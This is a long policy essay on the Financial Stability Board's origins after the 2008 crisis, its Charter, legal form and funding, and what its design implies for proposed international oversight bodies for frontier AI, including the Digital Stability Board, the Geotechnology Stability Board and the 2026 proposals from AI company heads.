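# What the Financial Stability Board Can Teach the Designers of an International AI Oversight Body

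## The 2008 crisis and the creation of the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an international body in which finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators agree on common policies to keep the world's financial system stable. The leaders of the G20, a forum of major economies, created it in April 2009, during the worst financial crisis since the Great Depression. It brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, along with international institutions and groupings of regulators, and has its secretariat in Basel, Switzerland (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The FSB cannot make law, and its *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025) carries a notice that its decisions "shall not be binding".

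Several writers and officials have proposed a body modeled on the FSB for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Whether that design would work for AI depends partly on what the G20 wanted the FSB to fix after the 2008 crisis, which began in the American mortgage market.

### How a few failures spread

In the years before 2007, securities firms pooled American home loans into mortgage-backed securities and cut these into slices, called tranches, that took losses in a fixed order from bottom to top. The lower tranches sold badly, so the firms pooled them again and issued new securities, known as collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), against the pool. Rating agencies gave most of a typical CDO their highest grade because they reasoned that if one security in the pool went bad, the next was unlikely to go bad at the same time. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the final report of the Financial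 Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry, reconstructs this chain. When house prices fell, borrowers defaulted in many regions at once, and the supposedly independent securities lost value together.

Foreign firms were part of this chain. The Swiss bank UBS arranged CDOs and was among the biggest losers from them. The American insurer AIG sold protection against CDO losses through credit default swaps, contracts whose seller collects a regular fee and pays out if a debt goes bad. AIG sold these swaps from a division in London, and according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), most of the division's first swap customers were European banks. Defaults on American mortgages could therefore weaken an American insurer and, through it, European banks that had never lent to an American homeowner.

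In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and AIG nearly did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed the ensuing panic on the opacity of the big firms' balance sheets and the tangle of connections among them. Lenders who could not tell which borrowers were about to fail had reason to stop lending to all of them, and credit markets seized up. Officials knew little more than the lenders did. A month before Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's derivatives contracts created.

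### Why national authorities could not cope alone

Lehman consisted of 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010) examined its failure and three others. ("Resolution" is the orderly winding-down or restructuring of a failing financial firm by public authorities.) Lehman managed its cash centrally from the American holding company, so when that company filed for bankruptcy, the London investment firm lost its source of cash. But the New York Fed agreed to lend to the American brokerage, and Barclays bought parts of it. Authorities in Switzerland, Japan, Singapore and half a dozen other places ran their own proceedings, each under its own law, with coordination that the committee called "limited, at best".

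By October 2008 the Icelandic bank Kaupthing had grown too large for Iceland to supervise or rescue. It operated in 13 jurisdictions and earned about 70 percent of its operating profits abroad. On 8 October Iceland's supervisor assured its German counterpart that Kaupthing would give its German branch enough cash to cover all deposits. The next day the Icelandic supervisor took control of Kaupthing and announced a full guarantee for domestic deposits, and the German authority froze payments at the branch. The Isle of Man, where a subsidiary of the bank's British arm had taken savings, promised depositors up to £150 million out of total reserves of £922 million.

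Good relations between supervisors did not always help. The Dutch and Belgian authorities had shared information about the Fortis group for years, yet they assessed its condition differently in the crucial weeks, and the group broke up along national lines. By contrast, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, in shares of 60.5, 36.5 and 3 percent. They based the split on the known proportions in which public authorities and institutional investors in the three countries already owned the bank. The committee concluded that without such a basis, national interests will most likely drive decisions, because taxpayers' money, insolvency law and political accountability are all national. It thought an international insolvency regime for financial firms, or a broad agreement on sharing losses, was unlikely in the near future.

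Rules that apply only within one country also allow regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move an activity to the place or legal form with the weakest rules. AIG is a clear example. Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011) reported that the inquiry counted among the causes of the failure AIG's decisions to set up its financial products unit in London and to select a weak American regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The risk of arbitrage also discourages governments from acting alone, because a country that tightens its rules may lose business to one that does not. The political scientist Helleiner, in *What Role for the New Financial Stability Board*, traces American support for the FSB partly to this worry. Voters wanted stricter rules after the crisis, and the US government wanted other countries to tighten theirs at the same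 time.

It is unclear how much of the damage a better international body could have prevented. The inquiry commission rejected the view that American regulators had lacked power. The Federal Reserve, for instance, could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending and did not. On that reading, the main failure was American regulators' unwillingness to use their powers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011) argues in reply that large firms also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom, in many cases under stricter rules than the American ones, and looks for causes common to both sides of the Atlantic, above all a credit bubble. Together, the two arguments make a good case for international coordination when a firm is failing in many countries at once, and for shared monitoring of risks that no single supervisor can see. They make a weaker case for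 relying on an international body to prevent crises, because regulators abroad will seldom persuade a regulator to use powers it has chosen not to use.

### The Financial Stability Forum, 1999 to 2008

The G20 leaders could build on work done after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when the G7, the group of seven leading industrial countries, asked Hans Tietmeyer, president of the German central bank, how financial authorities could work together better. In *International Cooperation and Coordination in the Area of Financial Market Supervision*, Tietmeyer (1999) found that many bodies watched parts of the financial system but none had the information to assess the risks to the whole system.

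Groups of regulators mostly dealt with what Tietmeyer called microprudential issues, meaning whether an individual bank or insurer was sound. A macroprudential approach also considers the whole system, including what happens when many firms do the same seemingly sensible thing at once. The difference later showed in the CDO market, where banks that bought protection from AIG looked safer on their own books while risk accumulated at AIG. The inquiry commission judged that officials had believed risk was spread out when it had become concentrated.

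Tietmeyer proposed a forum that would report to the G7 and be small enough for a real exchange of views. He saw no need for "sweeping institutional changes". Ministers endorsed the plan in Bonn in February 1999, and the Financial Stability Forum (FSF) met for the first time in Washington that April. Australia, Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Singapore joined within months. The Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *The Financial Stability Board I* counts forty members at that point: a chairman, 25 representatives of national authorities (21 of them from the G7) and 14 from international institutions and expert groupings.

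In October 1998 a working group of the G22, an informal group of developed and developing countries, had proposed a similar but broader forum, with the most important emerging markets as full members. It had also recommended voluntary peer review, in which officials of some countries assess the policies of another. The G7 left both ideas out of the Forum. In *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board*, Lombardi (2011) saw a basic problem with the Forum's legitimacy, since the countries whose practices it most wanted to improve had no seat.

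The Forum selected twelve international standards for worldwide adoption but had almost no means of getting countries to adopt them. Membership carried no obligations. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assessed compliance, and a government could refuse the assessment or block its publication. By September 2008, according to Helleiner, 126 countries had completed or begun an assessment, but China, Argentina, Indonesia and the United States had not. Pagliari (2013), in *Governing Financial Stability*, notes that American officials had been pressing emerging economies to accept an assessment while declining one for the United States. Some of those economies responded with what the scholar Andrew Walter calls "mock compliance", adopting a standard on paper without following it in practice.

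Before the crisis, the Forum's members discussed the growth of off-balance-sheet vehicles, signs of strain in American housing and the lack of rules for winding up cross-border firms, all of which turned out to matter a great deal. Pagliari found that these discussions were largely inconsequential because the authorities involved did not depart from the thinking of the time. Any body whose main product is a shared assessment of risk faces the same difficulty, since senior people can identify a danger together and then carry on as before.

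### The relaunch as the Financial Stability Board

Governments responded to the crisis by promoting the Forum, an outcome that is a little strange and that Pagliari calls partly paradoxical. But the Forum had been useful once the crisis began. It met in September 2007 and set up a working group under Mario Draghi, then governor of the Bank of Italy, which published a report with 67 recommendations in April 2008. When the G20 leaders held their first summit that November, they had a programme ready and followed it closely. They also told the Forum to admit emerging economies urgently.

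On 2 April 2009 the leaders' statement from the G20's *London Summit* (2009) established the FSB as the Forum's successor. Its members were all G20 countries, the Forum's existing members, Spain and the European Commission. Members now committed to implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, according to the FSB's first press release (Financial Stability Board, 2009). The FSB also took on tasks that the Forum had lacked, including reviewing the work of international standard-setting bodies, planning for the failure of large cross-border firms, and running early-warning exercises with the International Monetary Fund.

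The G20 leaders endorsed the founding Charter of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), dated 25 September 2009, at their Pittsburgh summit. They endorsed a revised version at Los Cabos, Mexico, on 19 June 2012. The revision reinforced the FSB's role in writing standards and getting members to carry them out. The FSB's *History of the FSB* records that it became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law on 28 January 2013.

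None of these steps gave the FSB legal authority over its members. It works through soft law, meaning agreed international rules that are not legally binding. Officials agree on a standard, each government implements it in its own way through statute, regulation or supervisory practice, and the other members review the result. A country that falls behind faces peer pressure, as Lombardi stresses, but no legal action. In 2009 remarks quoted by Helleiner, Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, explained why he expected this to work. Once countries have agreed to raise their standards together, each has a "huge interest" in holding the others to the agreement, because a rival that lowers its standards does so at their expense. The argument assumes that members can see when a rival is undercutting them and that they care about it.

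The FSB shares its work with a number of older bodies:

- The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, including how much capital they hold against losses.
- The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) does the same for securities markets.
- The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) covers insurance.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short.
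- The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors the economies of its member countries and, with the World Bank, assesses their financial sectors.
- The World Bank helps countries design and carry out financial reforms.
- The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in 1930, is the main channel for cooperation among central banks and hosts the FSB's secretariat.

### Why finance suggests itself as a comparison for AI

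Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An international AI oversight body would let states monitor these models, agree on common standards and check that countries apply them. The G20 asked the FSB to do roughly the same for finance. OpenAI, a leading developer, has backed the idea of a global body (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026).

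Most obviously, AI risks cross borders, as financial risks do. Someone in one country can use a model from another to attack a bank in a third, and financial authorities already treat this as their concern. In April 2026 the FSB was gathering information from its members about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to help regulators judge the risk of autonomous cyberattacks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). That August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote in his *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that frontier AI might materially change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He also asked authorities to support the safe release of models "on a global basis".

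Finance and AI also both depend heavily on a few very large firms, so an overseer could begin with a short list. In both fields, products change faster than rules. In AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, described the gap between the pace of AI development and effective safeguards as a critical challenge.

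Officials also know less about frontier AI models than the firms that develop them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on the work of more than 100 experts. According to the summary in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information to themselves, and tests before release do not always predict how a model will behave in use. The New York Fed was in a similar position with Lehman's derivatives, but it was asking about contracts that Lehman itself had written, whereas the developer of a frontier model may not know how the model will behave.

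One weakness of the comparison is that the FSB coordinates central banks and supervisors that had legal powers long before 2009. According to CADE's summary, only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to put AI risk management requirements into law, so a coordinating body for AI might have little to coordinate. The timing also differs. The G20 acted after Lehman and Kaupthing failed, when leaders had just seen the damage from uncoordinated responses, while advocates of an AI body hope to win the same commitment before a comparable disaster.

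These differences may matter more for some of the FSB's functions than for others. Its system for pooling warnings could suit AI even if its process for writing standards does not, and peer review might work among some states but not others. Which parts of the FSB would work if governments applied them to frontier AI, and under what conditions?

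## Proposals for an AI body on the FSB's model

Two pairs of writers have proposed AI oversight bodies modeled on the FSB. Robert Fay and Rohinton Medhora proposed a Digital Stability Board between 2019 and 2021, and Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in 2023. The most prominent proposals of 2026 came from the heads of AI companies, who prefer other models. These include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

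### The Digital Stability Board

Fay had held senior posts at Canada's central bank before he joined the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In November 2019 he argued in an Irish Times article, *Global tech could be regulated like global banks*, that platforms such as Google and Facebook resembled the few banks that had dominated world finance before the crisis. The platforms operated everywhere, outsiders could not see how they worked, and the little regulation that existed was national. Fay wanted world leaders to give a new board a mandate to deal with these problems, and he wanted any country or organization to be able to join it.

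Fay and Medhora (2021) added detail to the design in *A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies*, written for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. They drew on the FSB's history. In their view, the Financial Stability Forum had been a "talk shop", whereas the FSB, with a steering committee and a larger secretariat, managed a vast reform program without a treaty and despite powerful vested interests. This account gives the structure a little too much credit, because the FSB's members had also promised to implement standards and undergo peer review. A digital board would need the same promise from its members.

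Fay and Medhora gave the board five tasks:

- coordinate international standards, regulations and policies for big data, AI and the platforms;
- monitor whether countries and companies carry them out;
- assess risks in the digital economy that call for international action;
- try out new forms of regulation, for instance in "sandboxes", where firms test products under a regulator's eye;
- pass its findings on to other organizations and to countries with little expertise of their own.

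The first three are close to the FSB's own work, and most of the proposed structure also comes from the FSB. The G20 would create the board and receive its reports. A Plenary would meet at least once a year to set objectives, and working groups would report to it.

The two designs differ in who takes part and who is reviewed. Fay and Medhora attribute the FSB's success partly to open forums that include civil society, and they would include civil society and the platforms in the discussions at every Plenary meeting. Only officials sit in the FSB's Plenary. Outsiders can comment on the FSB's drafts but do not help make its decisions. For example, the FSB invited comments by 22 July 2026 on its proposed practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Fay and Medhora would also have their board review the platforms themselves, whereas the FSB reviews its member countries.

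Fay and Medhora expected the hardest fight to be over information. The board could not assess risks without access to the platforms' data and algorithms, which the companies would oppose giving. They pointed out that regulators had obtained comparable access in finance and pharmaceuticals, but those regulators were mostly national authorities with a legal right to demand it. A digital board without such authorities beneath it would have to rely on what the companies chose to share.

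They suggested a more modest starting point, which was for the board to coordinate standards for AI and data. Many organizations, including the International Telecommunication Union, already wrote such standards, but nobody coordinated them. Standards can fill the gap while laws catch up, and legislators often write them into law later. The board could do this work without access to company secrets. The rest of the agenda was very wide, covering privacy, disinformation, competition and election integrity, and countries disagree about what they want on nearly all of these. The FSB has one objective that its members share. A board for frontier AI might do better to copy that narrow focus than to take on the whole digital economy.

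### The Geotechnology Stability Board

In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) start from the macroprudential approach to finance and call its AI equivalent "technoprudentialism". Bremmer founded the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection AI at the time. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) defines the term as identifying and limiting systemic risks to global stability from new technologies before they occur, without choking off innovation.

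Bremmer and Suleyman argue for international oversight with no gaps between countries, because people can copy a trained model far more easily than a weapon, and a model that one country fails to control can do harm in all the others. They also say that the handful of companies that understand the models better than any government does must help write the rules. They would let companies sign international agreements, with states keeping a final veto.

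They thought one institution could not do all of this, so they proposed three, which Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) sets side by side. A scientific panel under the United Nations (UN) would establish the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. The United States, China and their largest technology companies would run an arms-control regime, with checks on advanced chips and data centers. The Geotechnology Stability Board would handle all the problems that fell between the remits of the other two.

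This third body copies the FSB quite closely. Technical officials would assess weak points in the system and coordinate the response of national authorities and standard-setters. The board would also treat the biggest AI companies as the FSB treats the biggest banks, as firms whose conduct matters to everyone. Direct contact with those companies would make it harder for them to avoid regulation by choosing a lenient home country.

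Bremmer and Suleyman also want the board to be able to take down an extremely dangerous model that someone has put on the internet, or to direct national authorities to do so. The FSB has never had the power to give such orders. An order would also be hard to carry out, since people who had already downloaded the model would keep their copies. But the proposal follows from Bremmer and Suleyman's premise that a single uncontrolled model can cause a catastrophe. If that is true, a system that relies on peer pressure and tolerates a few laggards is too weak. Either the danger depends less on the country with the weakest controls than they suppose, or the FSB is the wrong template for that part of the job.

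Eurasia Group also suggests that macroprudential governance operates "largely above normal politics", and that AI governance could do the same. The record in finance, from the American refusal of an assessment to the breakup of Fortis, gives little support for this. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves describe the United States and China as treating AI as a zero-sum contest. They propose handling the rivalry in the separate arms-control regime and leaving the board with technical work. That might work for tasks like comparing incident reports, but it would not work for taking down a Chinese or American model, which is a political act whoever orders it.

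When the two authors restated their principles in IMF's *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) four months later, the stability board was absent.

The UN took up the scientific panel more readily than the board. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI published an interim report in 2023 and a final report in 2024, both called *Governing AI for Humanity*. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) lists some of the final report's proposals for making national rules compatible, including a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange and a global data framework, but no body on the FSB's model. The standards exchange would do a little of what Fay and Medhora wanted from their proposed board.

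### The proposals of 2026

In February 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA" for AI, able to respond quickly to events, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, Altman's colleague Chris Lehane said OpenAI would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported. Lehane also compared the body to the IAEA, but he suggested that governments could build it by connecting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. An AI safety or security institute is a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to regulate. A network of national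 bodies that share what they know looks more like the FSB than the IAEA, which employs its own inspectors, so the IAEA may be the wrong comparison for what OpenAI described.

The White House showed no clear interest. Its officials had indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, and it was unclear whether they would accept guidelines that included China.

On 17 June, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies at their summit in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called there for a US-led standards body working with "the international democratic community", a phrase that seems to exclude China, at least at first. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that governments should accept the offer with two changes: government and civil society should help write the standards, which should cover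 the companies' conduct as well as technical matters, and compliance should be compulsory.

The Brookings commentary takes its precedents from finance: the FATF's blacklist and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce. (It dates the Basel Committee to the aftermath of 2008, but the committee was founded in 1974 and only Basel III followed the crisis.) Basel III has force because each country already had a bank regulator that could apply it, but few countries have an equivalent for frontier AI.

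Altman gave his own version in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Access to AI would give members a material reason to comply, which the FSB cannot offer. SiliconANGLE objects that outsiders see little of what happens inside data centers, so they could hardly tell whether a company was following the rules.

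Hassabis published the details of his plan two weeks later. In Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the standards body follows FINRA, a private regulator that the American brokerage industry pays for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. It would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on them. Any model above the threshold counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether or not its developer releases it openly.
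2. Developers voluntarily hand over such models up to 30 days before release, and the body tests them with federal agencies for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can sell it in the United States.
4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every quarter, and could coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger seemed great enough.

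Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind hoped to have his proposed watchdog running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The plan's legal force would be American, but Hassabis expects it to become international as other countries see it working and agree on shared standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stricter body, a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

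Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, came closest to its way of thinking. In June, after a US order restricting foreign access led Anthropic to shut down two of its models, he compared reliance on a few AI models with the links among banks that spread the 2008 crisis. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that he called the problem "model risk". *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (Gillies and Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option." He recommended diversifying but did not propose a new institution.

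None of these proposals takes the FSB as its model. Altman cited "international financial standards" alongside aviation rules and the IAEA, Brookings cited two bodies related to the FSB, and Carney drew on the financial crisis that led to its creation. Bremmer and Suleyman's proposal, now more than three years old, is the most recent one discussed here to name the FSB.

### How the rival models divide the work

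The choice among these models depends partly on which jobs need doing. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of those jobs, lists eight that an international body might perform. Four concern the technology: supporting safety research, building agreement on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

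An FSB for AI would cover four of the eight: agreement on risks, standards, help applying them, and a mild form of monitoring. Ho and colleagues divide those four between a Commission on Frontier AI, which would assess the science, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would deal with standards and compliance. They want to separate the experts from the officials so that governments cannot distort the findings to suit their interests. The FSB has no such separation, since the officials who assess a risk are largely the ones who decide what to do about it. Its warnings therefore reach people who can act on them, but those people also have reasons to play them down.

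| Body | Main work | Whom it checks |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Assesses what scientists know about climate change | Nobody |
| IAEA | Sets nuclear safety standards and inspects sites | States and their nuclear facilities |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets aviation standards and audits how states apply them | National aviation authorities |
| FINRA | Writes and enforces rules for American brokers | Firms |
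| FSB | Pools warnings, coordinates standards and reviews how members apply them | Member governments |

The IPCC works because it has a large body of science to summarize. Ho and colleagues note that its latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI when they wrote, and the IPCC's process is slow because governments approve its key documents line by line. Ho and colleagues thought that AI might need smaller, faster panels with less political authority. An IPCC for AI would not determine who acts on its findings, so it would complement an FSB for AI more than compete with it.

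The IAEA model appeals to people who fear that a state or company will cheat. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines an inspection agency with three other institutions, including a chip agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this and similar plans depend on technical tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects further objections, including that AI develops faster than institutions respond and that no event has united governments on the dangers of AI as Hiroshima did on those of the atomic bomb.

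Ho and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about inspection. Frontier training needs so much computing power that large projects may be hard to hide, and automated monitoring might let inspectors check them without exposing secrets. If hidden training is the main danger, a body modeled on the FSB would be a poor substitute for inspection, since the FSB has no inspectors and depends on what its members tell it.

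ICAO is the most similar of the four to the FSB. It checks whether governments have adopted and enforced the agreed rules. It differs from the FSB in the consequences, because states can close their airspace to flights from a country that fails. Ho and colleagues suggest an AI equivalent in which states refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate. That would give a standard much more force than peer review, if the countries with the leading developers agreed to take part.

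FINRA deals with firms in one country, so it could not replace an international body. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) raise several problems with using it as a model even within the United States. Industry funding reminds them of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose securities they graded and lost the public's trust in 2008. Developers currently decide, one release at a time, what outside testers may see. And a body with early access to every frontier model would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would keep industry money out of writing the standards and have developers commit to both funding and model access in a single multiyear contract.

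Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that the EU, the UK, South Korea or Japan would accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and they recommend reserving seats for allied governments. An FSB-style board could instead let each country have its own examiner, American or otherwise, and compare the examiners' methods and findings. On this view, the FINRA model would apply nationally and the FSB model internationally. The FINRA proposal would then help with the main weakness of the FSB analogy, the lack of national authorities for an international board to coordinate. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA by mid-July.

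### What existed by December 2026

Governments have acted on AI without waiting for an agreed design for an oversight body. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists dozens of declarations, principles and strategies from the G7, the G20, regional blocs and the UN. The Council of Europe opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Most of the rest are voluntary. Only a few of these arrangements do work that resembles the FSB's.

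The network of AI safety and security institutes comes closest to the FSB's model. Its members formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to exchange information about testing and risk and to promote recognition of one another's risk assessments, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*. Experts from the institutes have also tested frontier models jointly. But most institutes cannot order a developer to do anything, and the network has no counterpart to the finance ministers and central bank governors who can turn an FSB agreement into national policy.

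In 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed the terms of an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has roughly the same role for AI as the IPCC has for climate change. The Dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a voice they lack in the G7, but a meeting open to all UN members is a poor place to discuss a company's confidential test results.

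China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) treats as an emerging institution alongside existing ones. The United States is building its own arrangements, and Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents American state and federal laws as groundwork for a US-led global framework. The result is the divide described in the title of *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Two rival groupings might each copy parts of the FSB, but neither would include all the countries with leading developers.

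The main American step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* that November. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before the standards exist. The Accord could in time produce information that an international board would want to compare, but for now it is an arrangement between one government and companies based in its own country.

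Several of the FSB's functions therefore have no equivalent for AI. No international body regularly brings together officials with power over the leading developers to compare confidential information and agree on a response. The FSB was doing something like this with Mythos in April 2026, but only to protect the financial system. Nobody reviews whether governments have carried out the AI commitments they signed, or decides which of the many competing standards they should adopt. There is also no agreed international list of developers that every government should watch, like the one for the largest banks.

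Planning for a cross-border failure is also missing. If a model used in dozens of countries turned out to be dangerous, there would be no agreed procedure for deciding who warns whom, who asks the developer to withdraw it, or what happens to the hospitals and banks that depend on it. Hassabis's plan would have developers work with the American standards body on serious flaws found after release, so other governments would have to learn of them from Washington or the company.

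## Mandate, legal form and political backing

To fill the gaps in AI oversight, a new body would need a founding document, an office, and governments willing to back it. The FSB got all three quickly and easily by accepting limits on what it could do.

### The Charter

Under Article 1 of the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities and standard-setting bodies such as the Basel Committee. Its aims are to develop sound financial policies, get countries to carry them out, and address weaknesses "in the interest of global financial stability". The Charter does not define financial stability. Members therefore decide case by case whether a problem falls within the FSB's mandate, and have extended its work from banks to crypto-assets and AI without changing the objective.

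Article 2(1) gives the FSB ten tasks:

1. assess weak points in the global financial system, and the action they call for, from a macroprudential perspective;
2. promote coordination and the exchange of information among authorities;
3. monitor markets and advise on what new developments mean for regulation;
4. advise on the best ways of meeting regulatory standards, and monitor them;
5. review and coordinate the standard-setting bodies' policy work, so that it is timely and covers the gaps;
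6. set guidelines for supervisory colleges, in which the supervisors of one cross-border firm work together;
7. support planning for cross-border crises, especially those involving systemically important firms;
8. run early-warning exercises with the IMF;
9. promote members' implementation of what they have agreed, through monitoring, peer review and disclosure;
10. take on any other task its members agree on, within the Charter.

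None of these tasks includes a power to give orders.

Article 2(3) lets the FSB develop its own standards only to close a regulatory gap that threatens financial stability, and only where the area lies outside every other standard-setter's domain or the issue cuts across several sectors. The FSB is also supposed to work with the existing standard-setters, such as the Basel Committee, when it does this, so they need not see it as a competitor. The clause still leaves room for important work. The FSB's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the global standard-setter for resolving failing financial firms.

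Article 4 of the FSB's Charter requires it to account for its work by publishing reports and regularly informing the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and leaders of its progress. Bailey's letter of August 2026 on frontier AI was one of these reports. The Charter gives the G20 no vote on FSB business. The Plenary, the FSB's sole decision-making body, approves the work program and the budget, appoints the chair and amends the Charter. The G20's influence comes from the finance ministries in the Plenary, which answer to the same governments that meet as the G20.

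Article 23 states that the FSB Charter is not intended to create legal rights or obligations. Members commit in other articles to implement international standards and undergo peer review, but no court could enforce these commitments.

### Legal form, staff and money

In a report for the Los Cabos summit, the FSB (2012) judged that a treaty-based organization was not an appropriate legal form "at this juncture". It recommended an association under Swiss law, a form used by many Swiss clubs and charities. The association would give the FSB legal personality, while the Charter would continue to govern its policy work. The FSB became an association in January 2013 and made an agreement with its host, the BIS, for money and services (FSB, *Meeting of the Financial Stability Board in Zürich on 28 January*, 2013).

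The FSB has no assets, liabilities or revenue of its own. The FSB (2026) reported expenses of 15.2 million Swiss francs for the year to 31 March 2026. The BIS covered 14.9 million of this, or 98 percent, and the IMF and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority covered the rest. The total leaves out office space, computers and accounting, which the BIS provides free. More than a tenth of the total went on reimbursing staff for American income tax. The FSB (2025) had reported expenses of 13.0 million francs for 2023–24 and 15.6 million for 2024–25.

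At the end of March 2026 the secretariat had a headcount of 37.6. Most of its staff come from member authorities but work on BIS contracts. Only one was a secondee in the strict sense, with a contract at another institution. An office this small can serve the FSB because member institutions pay their own officials to sit on the FSB's committees. The chair receives no pay from the FSB either. The 15.2 million francs therefore covers only the secretariat, and the full cost of the FSB's work is considerably higher.

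The agreement with the BIS runs in five-year terms, and the current one ends in January 2028. In 2012 the FSB described this arrangement as part of a gradual approach. It said that after five years it would consider whether to negotiate its own legal immunities with Switzerland, and that it might introduce a membership fee. More than thirteen years later, the BIS still pays almost all of the FSB's costs.

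### What the design bought and what it cost

The FSB's first Charter took effect less than six months after the G20 leaders announced the new body, and no parliament had to ratify it. A treaty would have needed each country's approval, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, during a crisis in which governments wanted results within the year.

Members could also enlarge the mandate without a new negotiation among states. The 2009 *Financial Stability Board Charter* listed nine tasks. The 2012 revision added the task of promoting implementation, the clause on filling gaps and the article on accountability. According to the 2012 report, the gap-filling clause matched current practice, so the members were partly writing down what the FSB already did.

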